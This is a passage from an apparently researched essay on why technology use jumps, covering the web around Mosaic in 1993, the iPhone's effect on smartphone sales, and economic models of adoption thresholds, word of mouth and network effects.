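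The small base also explains the wild growth rates still quoted for 1993. Hughes says web traffic on NSFNET multiplied by 187 between January and December. An earlier edition of the same guide, reproduced in DomainGang's *Domain time capsule*, gives a factor of 414 between January and August. Both can be right only if traffic fell by half in the autumn, when every other measure was rising. The University of Chicago's *World Wide Web*, a timeline for students, gives 341,634 percent for the year, or about 3,400-fold.

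Counts of servers before and after Mosaic don't settle the question either, because the answer depends on which count we use for June 1993. W3C's chronology lists 26 reasonably reliable servers in November 1992. By mid-June 1993 Berners-Lee knew of about 75 registered ones, while Gray found 130 sites that month. If we use Berners-Lee's count, the number of servers had been doubling every 4.6 months and growth then sped up sharply, whereas Gray's count gives a doubling time of three months that hardly changed afterward.

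Requests to NCSA's server should reflect Mosaic's users most directly. History of Information's *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet in 1993* quotes a November 1993 New York Times report that these requests rose from almost 100,000 a day in June to almost 400,000 in October. Hughes gives 100,000 a week in July and about a million a week the following spring, so the newspaper probably mistook weekly figures for daily ones. Whether its figures were daily or weekly, requests were doubling every two months, faster than the number of sites. But these figures also start after the release of Mosaic 1.0, so they can't show whether the growth began before it.

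Total traffic on NSFNET shows no effect from Mosaic, because the web was too small to move it. Traffic roughly doubled every year, from 11.3 billion packets in October 1991 to 22.5 billion, 42.9 billion and 83.4 billion in the following Octobers. The number of networks connected to NSFNET, however, did start growing faster around the time Mosaic came out. It had grown by about 120 percent a year since 1991, and Paxson reports that the rate rose to about 190 percent in the eight months to March 1994. People may have been connecting to use Mosaic, but businesses had other reasons to join the internet in those months.

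Mosaic most likely made the web, which was already growing fast, grow faster during the first half of 1993, mainly through its test versions. It may have mattered more afterwards by sustaining that growth, an effect no chart can show because the growth rate would not have changed. Growth at a constant rate needs an ever larger supply of new users, and only so many people had Unix workstations. Without the Windows and Macintosh versions, or something like them, the web might have levelled off as X11 did.

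Mosaic's effect on public awareness is easier to see. The New York Times article that introduced the web to the paper's readers in December 1993 was mainly about Mosaic, which it described as a way for even novices to get around the internet. It mentioned the web only further down. The second international web conference, in October 1994, was titled "Mosaic and the Web", and about 2,000 people applied for its 1,300 places.

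### Other causes from the same months

Several events that could have helped the web grow took place within about ten weeks of each other. In February 1993 the University of Minnesota announced that it would charge some users of Gopher a licence fee. In March the rule against commercial use of the internet was interpreted more loosely. On 30 April, nine days after Mosaic 1.0 was released, CERN declared the web free for anyone to use.

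The first jump came in March, before the April decision by CERN that MacManus calls the tipping point, so the decision is unlikely to explain it. Nobody had been paying CERN before then, so the decision removed a worry about future fees rather than an existing charge. It probably mattered most to companies deciding whether to build products on the web, because they could now be sure that CERN would not follow Minnesota's example.

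Minnesota's fee does fit the timing. According to W3C's chronology, the fee caused many volunteers and employees to drop Gopher for the web, and Berners-Lee later called it "an act of treason". The university argued that Unix needed a licence too, and people still used it.

Gopher traffic kept growing through 1993, however, with no sign that people were abandoning it. The New York Times article from November put Gopher's growth that year at more than 400 percent, and in Sanders's monthly figures it grew roughly linearly until September 1994. The web overtook it in spring 1994 because the web was growing exponentially. Gopher's share of NSFNET traffic rose from 1.6 percent in June 1993 to 3.7 percent a year later, then fell to 2.5 percent by March 1995.

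Some of that Gopher traffic came from web users, because Mosaic could open Gopher menus as well as web pages. This hides some of Gopher's decline, and the web figures leave out part of what people did with Mosaic. The fee probably hurt Gopher more slowly, by discouraging people who were setting up new sites from choosing it. They also had a growing reason to prefer the web, since new sites made it more useful to readers, and a larger audience attracted more publishers.

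The internet began opening to business well before Mosaic. More than half of registered networks had been commercial since August 1991, according to *20 more fascinating facts from the Internet Index*. But businesses were slow to put up websites. Gray's figures imply two .com sites in June 1993 and about 1,800 in December 1994. Over the same period, all other sites grew 64-fold, from 128 to about 8,200, so the web would have boomed without the companies. Paxson found that Berkeley's traffic with .com addresses also jumped late. It had grown steadily by 72 percent a year until the autumn of 1993, then rose fivefold in the six months to April 1994.

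Cheaper PCs and modems are a weak explanation for the web's growth in 1993. Hughes guessed that the largest group of web users in the spring of 1994 were people at American universities, who could often connect through their campus. Berkeley's scientists did not need modems at work, and their use of the web grew faster than almost anyone's. "Internet in a box", a product meant to bring the web into homes, came out only in January 1994.

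### The boom of 1995 and early 1996

Home computers and commercial access probably mattered later. *The size and growth rate of the internet* estimates that internet traffic roughly doubled each year in the early 1990s, then grew about 100-fold over 1995 and 1996 combined. This is the clearest acceleration in any of the data, and it came nearly two years after Mosaic 1.0.

Part of this bend came from the web, the fastest-growing part of traffic, becoming a large share of the total. The web made up 16 percent of NSFNET traffic in December 1994. If it had kept growing tenfold a year while everything else kept doubling, total traffic would have grown about 19-fold in two years, much faster than before. This leaves roughly another factor of five to explain. The 100-fold estimate is rough, because NSFNET stopped carrying the main traffic in April 1995 and its statistics stopped too, but the gap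 is big enough to suggest that underlying growth also sped up as commercial networks took over and more homes went online.

The web overtook FTP as the largest source of traffic on NSFNET in that last month, April 1995, according to Living Internet's *Merit's History*. Even this milestone is uncertain, because networks had been leaving NSFNET since the previous winter, and those that stayed may not have been typical. If Gray's estimate is about right, half of all websites were commercial by January 1996, and .com sites made up more than half of those added since the end of 1994.

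## What did the iPhone add to existing smartphones, and how fast did people adopt them?

The iPhone was much easier to use than existing smartphones, especially for browsing the web, but it was worse than the best phones of 2007 in several other ways. Smartphone sales were already growing by about 60 percent a year when Apple began selling the iPhone on 29 June 2007, and they grew more slowly over the next five years. The launch probably changed what kind of smartphone people bought, and what they did with it, more than it changed how many they bought.

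Smartphones' growth before the iPhone is easier to see than the web's growth before Mosaic, because smartphones had been on sale for years and research firms were counting them every quarter.

### Smartphones before 2007

According to Pew Research Center's *Smartphone Adoption and Usage*, most definitions of a smartphone require internet access and the ability to install programs, or apps. The first phone with a mobile operating system was the IBM Simon of 1994, according to McGraw-Hill Education's *We've Gotta Have It* (2013). By the early 2000s, buyers could choose phones from Palm, a maker of pocket organizers; the email-focused BlackBerry from Research In Motion (RIM); or a wide range of phones from Nokia and others that ran the Symbian operating system.

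Symbian had 67 percent of the smartphone market in 2006, compared with 14 percent for Microsoft, 7 percent for RIM and 5 percent for Palm's system, according to Canalys' *64 million smart phones shipped worldwide in 2006* (2007). The same report estimates that total smartphone shipments grew 63 percent that year. *Recommendations For Smartphone Project Success* (Wood, 2007), a presentation from Symbian itself, reports that shipments of Symbian phones rose from 2.0 million in 2002 to 14.4 million in 2004 and 51.7 million in 2006.

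The market kept up this pace in 2007, with little help from Apple. Palm Infocenter's *Smartphones Showed Strong Growth in 2007* reports Canalys's finding that shipments of smartphones and similar handhelds rose 60 percent that year, the same rate as in 2006. Growth climbed every quarter and reached 72 percent in the last one, when Apple sold 2.3 million iPhones. Without those phones, growth in that quarter would still have been about 60 percent, or higher if some of the buyers would have bought another smartphone instead.

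Americans had less reason to notice the boom, with several years of rapid growth in Europe and Asia before 2007. Smartphones made up only 6 percent of the mobile phones sold in the United States in 2006, according to a Technology Review article quoted in *Yes, smart phones are actually underhyped* (Pink, 2012). North America was also by far Nokia's weakest region.

### The parts that Apple combined

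Phones that played music, phones with touchscreens and phones that ran apps all existed before the iPhone. Invention & Technology's *Killer Apps* (2009) lists a Samsung phone from 2000 with a music player; the Handspring Treo 180 from 2002, on which users could install small programs; and the LG Prada, a touchscreen phone released shortly before the iPhone.

Most touchscreens of the time were resistive, so the user had to press two layers together, usually with a stylus. A capacitive screen instead senses the conductivity of a finger, so a light touch is enough. Quartz traces the iPhone's version to Wayne Westerman and John Elias at the University of Delaware, who in the late 1990s developed multitouch, which follows several fingers at once and recognizes gestures. Their company, FingerWorks, made keyboards and trackpads until Apple bought it in early 2005. According to TechSpot, Apple first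 tried the technology in tablet prototypes. Myron Krueger had already demonstrated pinching to zoom in the 1980s, around the time of the first Macintosh, as Dubroy points out in *An In-Depth Look at the User Experience of iPhone Safari*.

The chips and batteries had improved over decades for other reasons. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries for camcorders in 1991, and laptop makers then adopted them. As chipmakers shrank transistors, each calculation used less energy, until a chip powerful enough for a useful operating system could run on a pocket-sized battery. According to Quartz, a device with the iPhone's performance would have been impossible to build in 1987 and far too expensive in 1997.

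The iPhone's software was a reduced version of Mac OS X, Apple's desktop operating system. Engineers got it running on ARM chips, a low-power design common in phones. OS X descended from the software of the NeXT, the computer on which Berners-Lee had written the first web browser.

Putting these parts together took more than two years of secret work. Early prototypes barely ran for three hours on a charge, and Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, wanted at least five. According to TechSpot, the engineers closed the gap largely by rewriting the web browser, for example to pause animations when nobody was using it. When Jobs presented the iPhone on 9 January 2007, it was still so unreliable that he had to follow a rehearsed sequence of tasks to avoid a crash.

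### The first iPhone and the Nokia N95

At the time, the phone that gadget enthusiasts wanted was the Nokia N95, according to Linge (2017), a professor of computer networking. Nokia had announced it four months earlier.

| Feature | Nokia N95 | First iPhone |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile data | 3G | 2G, which is slower |
| Wi-Fi | Yes | Yes |
| Satellite positioning (GPS) | Yes | No |
| Camera | 5 megapixels, with video | 2 megapixels, no video |
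| Storage | Up to 8 GB | 4 or 8 GB |
| Screen | 2.6 inches | 3.5 inches, multitouch |
| Typing | Slide-out phone keypad | Keyboard on the screen |
| Apps from other companies | Yes | Not until July 2008 |

The N95 was clearly ahead of the iPhone on mobile data, positioning, the camera and apps. A chart of the best camera or the fastest connection in any phone would have shown no jump in 2007. In its first year, the iPhone did not fully meet the usual definition of a smartphone, because its owners could not install programs without hacking it.

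Ten years after the iPhone's launch, an article in The Conversation argued that the phone was not very innovative technically and that its novelty was the idea of a hand-held computer that could also make calls. This is fair to Nokia, but it leaves out technical progress that a feature list doesn't show. A touchscreen that smoothly tracks several fingers is also hard to engineer, and its benefit is harder to quantify than a camera's megapixels.

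### A phone for browsing the web

The iPhone's main improvement was in browsing. The phone industry had spent a decade trying to build a separate mobile internet, with its own pages and services. West and Mace argue in *Browsing as the killer app* that Apple succeeded by treating the phone as another way to reach the existing web. Earlier mobile browsers had struggled with sites designed for larger screens, but iPhone users could see a page and zoom in with two fingers on the part they wanted.

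Comscore's *80 percent of iPhone Users in France, Germany and the UK* (2008) reports that 80 percent of iPhone owners in those countries used the phone's browser for news or information in the three months to May 2008. The figure was 32 percent for people with Windows, Palm or Symbian smartphones and 11 percent for all mobile users. For email, the figures were 70, 26 and 8 percent.

The iPhone's design can't explain the whole gap. iPhone buyers were a small group of early enthusiasts, who would probably have browsed more than average on any phone. They also had to take a data plan. Pacific Standard's *Why the iPhone Won* says that in the United States, people with limited plans had to watch their time online, while iPhone owners had already paid and could look up a restaurant without thinking about it. American figures from the same research firm fit this explanation. Datamation's *Survey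 Says iPhone Tops Other Smartphones for Web Access* gives 85 percent for iPhone users and 58 percent for other smartphone users, a much smaller gap than in Europe.

Still, four in five of the first European owners used the iPhone's browser, which is impressive for a phone without 3G. Quartz claims that the browser would have been nearly unusable without 3G. Ease of use apparently mattered more to these owners than speed.

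The low figure for other smartphones also shows a weakness in the sales counts, which treat these phones and iPhones alike. Two thirds of their owners did not use the browser, so many had presumably bought a Symbian phone as a good ordinary phone.

### What people predicted in 2007

The best-known wrong forecast came from Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, who dismissed the iPhone as the most expensive phone in the world and useless to business customers because it had no keyboard. He was right about the price. Apple charged $499 or $599 in June, then cut the more expensive model to $399 in September.

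Canalys published its review of the 2006 market a month after Jobs presented the iPhone, and did not mention Apple. Canalys predicted that Symbian's sales would be hard to match in the near future. Symbian kept its lead until 2011, when it lost it mostly to Android, which was not yet on sale in 2007.

Other forecasters correctly predicted how phone use would change. Within a day or so of the presentation, Moll (2007) wrote in *Why iPhone won't revolutionize the mobile web landscape* that the iPhone would transform the experience of browsing on a phone, but not the industry as a whole anytime soon. That July, the research firm Forrester predicted the end of stripped-down websites for phones, as Fortt (2007) reported in *Forrester*. Moll's forecast was probably the most accurate of the year, because it distinguished one owner's experience from the size of the market.

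In early 2008, a Canalys analyst called the iPhone's launch a "wakeup call to the market leaders" but warned that Apple's exclusive deals with single phone companies might limit its sales (MacDailyNews, *Apple iPhone grabs 28% of US smartphone market*, 2008).

### The second launch, in July 2008

iPhone sales were uneven in the first year. Apple's *Revised Quarterly Income Statement Information* lists 270,000 sold by the end of June 2007, 1.1 million in the next three months and 2.3 million in the quarter that included Christmas. Sales then fell to 1.7 million the next quarter and 0.7 million in the spring of 2008, as a new model approached. The total after a year was 6.1 million. By comparison, Engadget's *Give up* (2008) reports that 77.3 million Symbian phones were sold in 2007 alone.

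The iPhone did poorly in Europe, where faster networks were common and phone companies subsidized rival handsets. Comscore noted that a single version of the N95 had more than twice as many users as the iPhone across Britain, Germany and France.

On 11 July 2008 Apple released the iPhone 3G, which had GPS and fast mobile data. It sold a million in three days. Between July and September Apple sold 6.9 million iPhones, more than in the whole of the previous year. Not all of them had reached customers by then. Fortune's *iPhone sales grew 245% in 2008* (2009) gives an estimate of 4.7 million sold to end users that quarter from Gartner, another research firm, which thought that about two million were sitting in stock. (Pacific Standard has Apple reaching 13.7 million by the end of 2008. That was the figure for the year 2008 alone, and the total since launch was 17.4 million.)

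Several things changed at once, so nobody can say exactly which caused the jump. The phone was faster, and Apple introduced it in many more countries. In the United States, AT&T now subsidized it, cutting the price from $399 to $199. AT&T also raised the monthly data charge by $10, so the phone cost slightly more than before over a two-year contract. Many buyers evidently cared more about the upfront price than the total cost.

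The App Store opened that same week, but it can't explain much of the first rush because it offered only about 500 apps. Its effect came later, as the selection grew. By December 2009 it had more than 100,000 apps, while Android's equivalent had 15,000, according to Marcus Spectrum Solutions' *FCC's 14th Wireless Competition Report*. By then the apps were helping to sell phones, which gave developers more reason to write apps.

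### Android and the growth after 2009

Google's engineers had been designing Android for phones with keyboards and small screens. TechSpot says they abruptly shifted their focus to touchscreens after seeing the iPhone. The first Android phone, the T-Mobile G1, went on sale in late 2008, and the first to sell well was Motorola's Droid in 2009.

The table uses Gartner's estimates of sales to end users. The figures for 2007 and 2008 come from Gartner (2009), and those for 2009 and 2010 from a table reproduced by Hexus. The 2011 figures come from the University of North Dakota, as do the shares used to calculate the later Android figures. The rest come from Gartner (2014), Gartner (2015) and Gartner (2016). The 2012 total is calculated back from the 2013 growth rate.

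| Year | All smartphones (millions) | Growth | iPhones (millions) | Android phones (millions) | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 122 | – | 3.3 | 0 | First iPhone; price cut |
| 2008 | 139 | 14% | 11.4 | Under 1 | iPhone 3G; App Store; first Android phone |
| 2009 | 172 | 24% | 24.9 | 6.8 | Motorola Droid |
| 2010 | 297 | 72% | 46.6 | 67.2 | Android touchscreen phones from many makers |
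| 2011 | 473 | 59% | About 89 | About 219 | Verizon sells the iPhone |
| 2012 | About 680 | 44% | 130 | About 450 | iPhone 5 |
| 2013 | 968 | 42% | 151 | – | Smartphones outsell other phones |
| 2014 | 1,200 | 28% | – | – | Two thirds of phones sold are smartphones |
| 2015 | 1,400 | 14% | – | – | Slowest fourth quarter since 2008 |

Growth in the smartphone market slowed in 2008, the iPhone's first full year. The market grew 14 percent by one estimate and 37 percent by Nokia's, which Directions on Microsoft (2009) reports, but both are well below the 60 percent growth before the launch. Gartner blamed the slowdown on the recession and the cost of data plans. RIM, whose BlackBerrys mostly still had keyboards, increased its sales by 11.4 million phones that year, more than Apple's increase of 8.1 million.

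Smartphone sales accelerated most in 2010, three years after the iPhone's launch. They rose by 124 million that year, and Android accounted for 60 million of the increase. Symbian, often remembered as a casualty of the iPhone, added 31 million, while the iPhone added 22 million. Gartner attributed Apple's growth largely to expansion into new countries and the end of exclusive deals, according to Engadget's *Gartner and IDC dispute Android's dominance over Symbian in Q4 2010* (2011). By then 185 phone companies sold the iPhone. Gartner also said that Apple, unlike Android, was not aiming at the mass market.

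Apple's sales kept rising, and its share of the smartphone market grew from 14 percent in 2009 to 19 percent in 2012 before falling to 16 percent in 2013. Apple (2012) reported 26.9 million iPhones sold between July and September 2012, 24 times as many as in the same months of 2007. By 2015, Gartner attributed the market's remaining growth partly to low-cost phones in emerging markets.

### Ownership in the United States

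In May 2011, when Pew first measured smartphone ownership separately, 35 percent of American adults had a smartphone. By the spring of 2013, 56 percent did. These figures are self-reported, and Pew found that many owners were unsure what their phones could do.

In the 2011 survey, only 24 percent of smartphone owners had an iPhone, while 35 percent had an Android phone and the same share as Apple's had a BlackBerry (Boulton, 2011, *Android Smartphones Used by 35% of U.S. Users*). Four years after the iPhone's launch, about one in twelve of all adults had one.

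Technology Review called the spread of smartphones one of the fastest on record. Anorak's *Smartphones* quotes the magazine's calculation that they spread from 5 to 40 percent of Americans in about four years, a pace only television had matched. Landline telephones took about 45 years to go from 5 to 50 percent of households.

The comparison favors smartphones a little, since they had further to go to reach 50 percent. Landlines also required a wire to every house. Pew found that 83 percent of American adults had a mobile phone in 2011, so most smartphone buyers were replacing a phone they already carried and paid for every month.

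### How much did the launch of June 2007 contribute?

The first iPhone's own sales contributed very little to the growth of the smartphone market. Apple sold about six million before replacing it, in a market of well over 100 million a year. If smartphone sales had kept growing by 60 percent a year from 2007, they would have reached about 1.3 billion in 2012, nearly double the actual figure. That is not a realistic forecast, since growth has to slow as a market fills up, but it does show that worldwide sales did not jump above the earlier trend after the launch.

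North America is the best place to look for a larger effect, because Apple sold most of its early iPhones there. Canalys' *Global smart phone shipments rise 28%* (2008) found that the American market more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2008, while the world market grew by 28 percent. Apple surely caused some of that difference. But North American shipments had also more than doubled in 2007, to 20.9 million, and iPhones can account for at most about a third of that increase.

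The iPhone's indirect effect was larger. Rivals copied the design, and by 2010 the leading Android phones looked much like iPhones. By 2015 nearly every phone sold had a multitouch screen and a proper browser, but the launch deserves only part of the credit. Other companies were already moving towards touchscreens, as the LG Prada shows, and chips, networks and data plans were improving anyway. Android also existed before the iPhone. Without the iPhone, Android phones would probably have gone on sale with keyboards first and touchscreens some years later.

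Most of the growth in smartphone numbers would therefore probably have happened without the June 2007 launch, though perhaps a few years later in the United States. The iPhone's sales owed more to the July 2008 changes, and to the phone companies that began offering it afterwards, than to the original launch. The first model's main contribution was to show the rest of the industry what kind of phone to build, much as Wilbur Wright's banked turns had shown French builders what kind of aeroplane to build.

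## How can steady improvement produce a sudden jump in use?

Use of a technology can jump while its capability improves no faster than before, because other factors determine when people start using it. The product may not yet be good or cheap enough for most people. They may not have heard of it, or may doubt that it works. It may have too few users to be useful to them, or they may lack something else they need to benefit from it. Economists have modelled all of these obstacles, and several of the models produce the same curve of adoption over time.

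### Thresholds that lie close together

Each of the shopkeepers who waited for a translation device to make fewer mistakes had an adoption threshold, the quality or price at which a person or firm starts to use a technology. The economic historian Paul David built a general model on this idea in the 1960s, while trying to explain why grain farmers in the American Midwest took so long to buy Cyrus McCormick's mechanical reaper.

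*Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (David, 2003) recounts the argument that a reaper paid for itself only on farms above a certain size, because it cost the same however much wheat a farmer grew but saved labour on every acre. A farmer with less land could know all about the reaper and still be right not to buy one. Large farms bought first, and smaller ones followed as labour became more expensive relative to machines and as McCormick improved the 1834 design.

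Suppose people's thresholds for a product follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 100 quality points and a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of people have thresholds between 90 and 110. Quality starts at 80 and rises by 5 points a year.

| Year | Quality | Share using it (standard deviation 10) | Share using it (standard deviation 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 2% | 0% |
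| 1 | 85 | 7% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 90 | 16% | 2% |
| 3 | 95 | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 105 | 69% | 84% |
| 6 | 110 | 84% | 98% |

Use rises from 2 to 84 percent in six years, or in three if people differ half as much. If the product had started at a quality of 50, it would have improved at the same pace for another six years with almost no users. Anyone who judged the engineers by their sales during those years would have thought they were making no progress.

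David showed that a threshold model reproduces exactly the S-shaped curve that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn if farm sizes follow a particular distribution and the break-even size shrinks by a constant percentage each year. The curve's steepness is then the rate at which the break-even size shrinks multiplied by a measure of how closely farm sizes bunch together. If the break-even size shrinks by 10 percent a year and the bunching measure is 4, the steepness is 0.4 on Griliches's scale, and adoption takes ten years to go from 12 to 88 percent. Doubling the bunching measure to 8 shortens this to five years.

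A steep curve may therefore mean only that buyers were very similar, not that the product was great. Griliches had read the steepness as a sign of how profitable the new seed was, but in David's version it isn't evidence of profitability.

### Word of mouth

In a word-of-mouth model, use can spread even if the product never improves. Everyone would benefit from the product from the start, but people learn about it only from those who already use it. The economist Edwin Mansfield proposed this model in 1961 to explain how new industrial machinery spread.

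Let n be the share of people who have adopted. Someone who has not adopted meets an adopter with probability n, and the share of people still to be won over is 1 − n, so

yearly increase in n = r × n × (1 − n),

where r measures how often people meet and how readily they are persuaded. This is the logistic equation, and it produces the S-curve. Growth is nearly exponential while n is tiny, because 1 − n is then close to one, and it slows after n = 50 percent because adopters mostly meet other adopters. With r = 1, use takes 2.4 years to go from 1 to 10 percent, and 4.4 years to go from 10 to 90 percent.

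David doubted that ignorance was the main thing holding back corn farmers. Hybrid plants drew more from the soil, so a farmer might need fertilizer tanks, new wells and more weed control, as well as enough credit to buy fresh seed after a bad harvest. Farms differed in these respects, and some well-informed farmers had good reason to wait.

Use can follow the same curve even if no firm switches methods. Suppose firms that use a cheaper method make more profit, reinvest it and grow by 50 percent a year, while other firms stay the same size. The method's share of output then follows a logistic curve, rising from 2 to 84 percent in about 14 years.

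So we can't tell what produced an adoption curve from its shape alone. In *Innovation diffusion in time and space*, Kandler and Steele (2009) found that even a map of adoption over time can fit either differing thresholds or social learning, and that telling the two apart requires more information about the case. They think both probably contribute.

A demonstration at launch should help a great deal if people are merely uninformed, but it can't make a mechanical reaper profitable on a farm that is too small.

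### Network effects

Unlike these two models, a network effect can produce a true jump in use. A network effect is the gain each user gets from others using the same technology.

The effect is direct for a telephone or fax machine, since each new owner is someone else to call or fax. It can also be indirect. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, point out that buyers of a personal computer care how many other people buy similar machines, because more buyers attract more software. Similarly, browsers attract more websites as they gain users, and phones attract more apps.

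Cabral, in *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*, works out when a network effect is strong enough to make use jump. People differ in how much they value the technology, and we can call a person's valuation their type, t. Someone of type t gains

t × ((1 − k) + k × n),

where n is again the share of people who have adopted and k, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the network effect. If k is 0, other users make no difference. If k is 1, the technology is useless to its only owner. The cost of using it, c, falls steadily.

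People with high t adopt first. Call the borderline type T, and let F(T) be the share of people whose type is below T. Everyone above T has adopted, so n = 1 − F(T). The borderline person's gain just equals the cost, which gives

T × (1 − k × F(T)) = c.

As the cost falls, T has to fall too, to bring in people who value the technology less. This changes the left side in two ways. Each newcomer has a lower type, which reduces the gain, but each also enlarges the network, which raises it. As long as the first change is larger, a small fall in cost brings in a few more people and then stops. If the second is larger, the next person in line would gain more than the last one did, so that person joins too, and so does the one after. Calculus shows that this happens wherever

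k × (F(T) + T × f(T)) > 1,

where f(T) is the density of people around type T, or how closely they bunch there.

If types are normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the expression in brackets never exceeds about 2.64, so a jump requires k to be above 1/2.64, or about 0.38. The table shows what happens when k is above and below that value.

| Cost | Share using it, k = 0.25 | Share using it, k = 0.5 |
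|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 6% | 0% |
| 4.5 | 36% | 0% |
| 4.0 | 78% | 0.1% |
| 3.6 | 91% | 2% |
| 3.5 | 92% | 4% |
| 3.4 | 94% | 93% |

With the weaker network effect, use rises smoothly as the cost falls. With the stronger one, hardly anybody adopts until the cost falls to about 3.46, when use jumps from 10 to 92 percent. As in the threshold model, adoption is more sudden when people are more alike. If people's types varied twice as much, a jump would require k to be above about 0.57, and the one in the right-hand column would disappear.

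Cabral does not expect a vertical line in real data, because people need time to notice that others have joined. Suppose the cost in the right-hand column stays at 3.4, 10 percent of people have adopted, and everyone decides each month based on the previous month's number of users. Use then follows another S-curve, reaching 21 percent after four months, 48 percent after seven and 90 percent after ten.

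### Two stable levels of use

At a cost of 3.6, the table gives 2 percent use for the stronger network effect, but 88 percent would be just as stable. Use can stay at 2 percent because almost nobody else wants to join when so few people use the technology. If 88 percent already used it, almost nobody would want to leave. The tipping point between these levels is about 31 percent. If something pushed use above that, it would keep rising to 88 percent even if the cost fell no further.

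Economists disagree about which level to expect. Cabral thinks it most reasonable that use stays low until the low level is no longer possible, which here happens when the cost falls to 3.46. In *Critical Mass and Network Size* (1995), Economides and Himmelberg also find three possible network sizes at some prices, with an unstable one in the middle, but they expect the market to settle on the largest. With Cabral's numbers, use would then jump much earlier, at a cost of about 3.81, from under 1 percent to about two thirds.

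Buyers would have to coordinate very well to manage that. A widely watched launch could help by giving each person a reason to expect others to join. It could therefore start a rapid rise in use without changing the product or its price, but only if the cost is in the range where both levels are stable. At a cost of 4.5, the same publicity would bring in some curious people who would soon give up.

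### The fax machine

The fax machine is the usual real example. In *Critical Mass and Network Evolution in Telecommunications* (Economides and Himmelberg, 1994), the story begins with a technical standard from the late 1970s that let different makers' machines communicate. In the early 1980s a machine cost more than $2,000, and by 1983 Americans still had fewer than a million of them. The average price fell to about $500 in 1985 and $250 in 1987. The market had been growing by about 20 percent a year, but demand more than doubled in 1987 and again in 1988. By 1991 more than 10 million machines were in use. (The paper also contains an estimate of 7.6 million for 1992, so the totals are rough.)

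Economides and Himmelberg note that the steepest fall in price came well before the surge, and they credit most of the surge to the growing number of people one could fax. They also identify a second cause, unrelated to networks. Buyers have a reason to wait while prices are falling quickly. Buying now instead of next year costs a year's interest on the price, plus the amount the price falls during that year. At the 20 percent interest rate they assume, buying a $500 machine a year early costs $225 if its price is about to fall by $125. Once the price has settled at $250, buying a year early costs only $50. The cost of buying early has then fallen by more than three quarters, although the price has only halved.

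Buyers may therefore wait while a technology is steadily improving and adopt it once improvement slows. David and a colleague, Olsen, found the same condition for factories buying automated machinery. They added that the machines get cheaper partly because their makers gain experience from selling them, so if every buyer waits for a better model, that model takes longer to arrive.

Economides and Himmelberg's statistical estimate of the network effect is weak evidence. They had only about 15 yearly observations, and the estimated effect was so large that they called it "somewhat troubling". With so little data, it would be hard to rule out the simpler explanation that many small offices had price thresholds between $500 and $250.

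Cabral suggests a better test for network effects, based on how much each adopter uses the technology. If people differ in their thresholds for adopting, the keenest users join first. Without a network effect, average use falls from then on. With a strong one, it rises at first, as everyone gains more people to contact, and falls later, when occasional users join. If the technology spreads by word of mouth instead, early adopters are no keener than later ones, so average use stays level without a network effect and keeps rising with one.

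The number of pages sent per fax machine rose and then fell, which fits differing thresholds combined with a strong network effect. But as Cabral admits, offices shared their machines less as prices dropped, so pages per machine could have fallen while pages per person kept rising, which would fit word of mouth. The early rise is more useful evidence than the later fall because only a network effect produces a rise in these models, though cheaper phone calls might also have caused it.

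### Switching from an older technology

Most new technologies have to replace an older one that already has its own network of users. *A Punctuated-Equilibrium Model of Technology Diffusion* (Loch and Huberman, 1999) describes two technologies, each of which improves in small steps and becomes more useful as more people adopt it. People repeatedly choose between them with imperfect knowledge of how good each one is. The model has two stable outcomes, one in which nearly everyone uses the old technology and one in which nearly everyone uses the new one. The population shifts between them suddenly, and it may never shift to the better one.

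In a simplified example, an old messaging system has a quality of 100 and gains 2 points a year. A new one starts at 60 and gains 10 points a year, so the two are equally good after five years. But being on the same system as everyone else is worth another 20 points, so nobody will switch alone until the new system is 20 points better, which takes seven and a half years. By then it has been the better system for two and a half years without gaining any users, and everyone switches at once.

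The shift can also come early, while the new system is still the worse product. From two and a half years on, it is less than 20 points behind, so if everyone were already using it, nobody would want to go back. If enough people try it by mistake, out of curiosity, or because somebody organizes them, the rest may follow.

Loch and Huberman find that when people switch to a new technology depends on how strongly they resist switching. If resistance is high, they can switch after the new technology has caught up with the old one, and if it is low, they can switch before then, provided the new technology is improving faster. But resistance is hard to measure in advance, and inferring it afterwards from how long people took to switch would make the explanation circular.

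### Moving a technology into a new use

All these models take the group of possible users as given. The management scholar Daniel Levinthal instead considers what happens when a technology reaches a different group. In *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change* (1998), he argues that the decisive event in many apparent revolutions is applying the technology to a new purpose, not transforming it. He calls this speciation, after the biological process in which part of a population moves to a new habitat and evolves into a separate species.

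The technology then develops quickly for two reasons. Users in the new setting want something different from it, so engineers start improving features that nobody had cared about. These users may also have much more money to spend. The improved version may become good enough to spread to other uses and replace older technologies there.

Levinthal's example is wireless communication. In the late 1880s the German physicist Heinrich Hertz produced and detected radio waves to test a theory of electromagnetism. His apparatus only had to work across a laboratory. Range began to matter in the 1890s, when Guglielmo Marconi used similar equipment to send telegraph messages. Ships could not trail a cable, so shipping companies and navies would pay for a signal that reached a few miles further. Sending speech required a continuous wave instead of bursts of sparks, so engineers developed new transmitters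 and receivers. Broadcasting, which took off in the 1920s, reused equipment meant for private conversations. It depended on anyone being able to listen in, which had been a nuisance for telephone companies.

Each new use of radio needed only modest changes to existing equipment, and the large changes came after that use had begun. Yet the technology seemed sudden to a family buying its first radio set.

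Levinthal claims only that the new version may spread after a successful move, not that it will. Ron Adner, who has also written about the idea with Levinthal, is more critical of how other scholars have applied it. In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, Adner and Kapoor (2016) complain that most research of this kind asks where a new technology will develop, then assumes that it will dominate once it is on sale. Also, not every breakthrough starts with a borrowed technology that needs little change. The Wrights borrowed the petrol engine from the motor car, but they had to work out control in the air for themselves.

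### Public proof

People who have heard of a product may still doubt that it works. *Innovation Adoption by Forward-Looking Social Learners* (Frick and Ishii, 2024) studies how such people behave when they know they can learn more by waiting. If a good product is worth 1 to its buyer and a bad one −1, someone who thinks a product has a 40 percent chance of being good expects to lose 0.2 by adopting it, and so waits.

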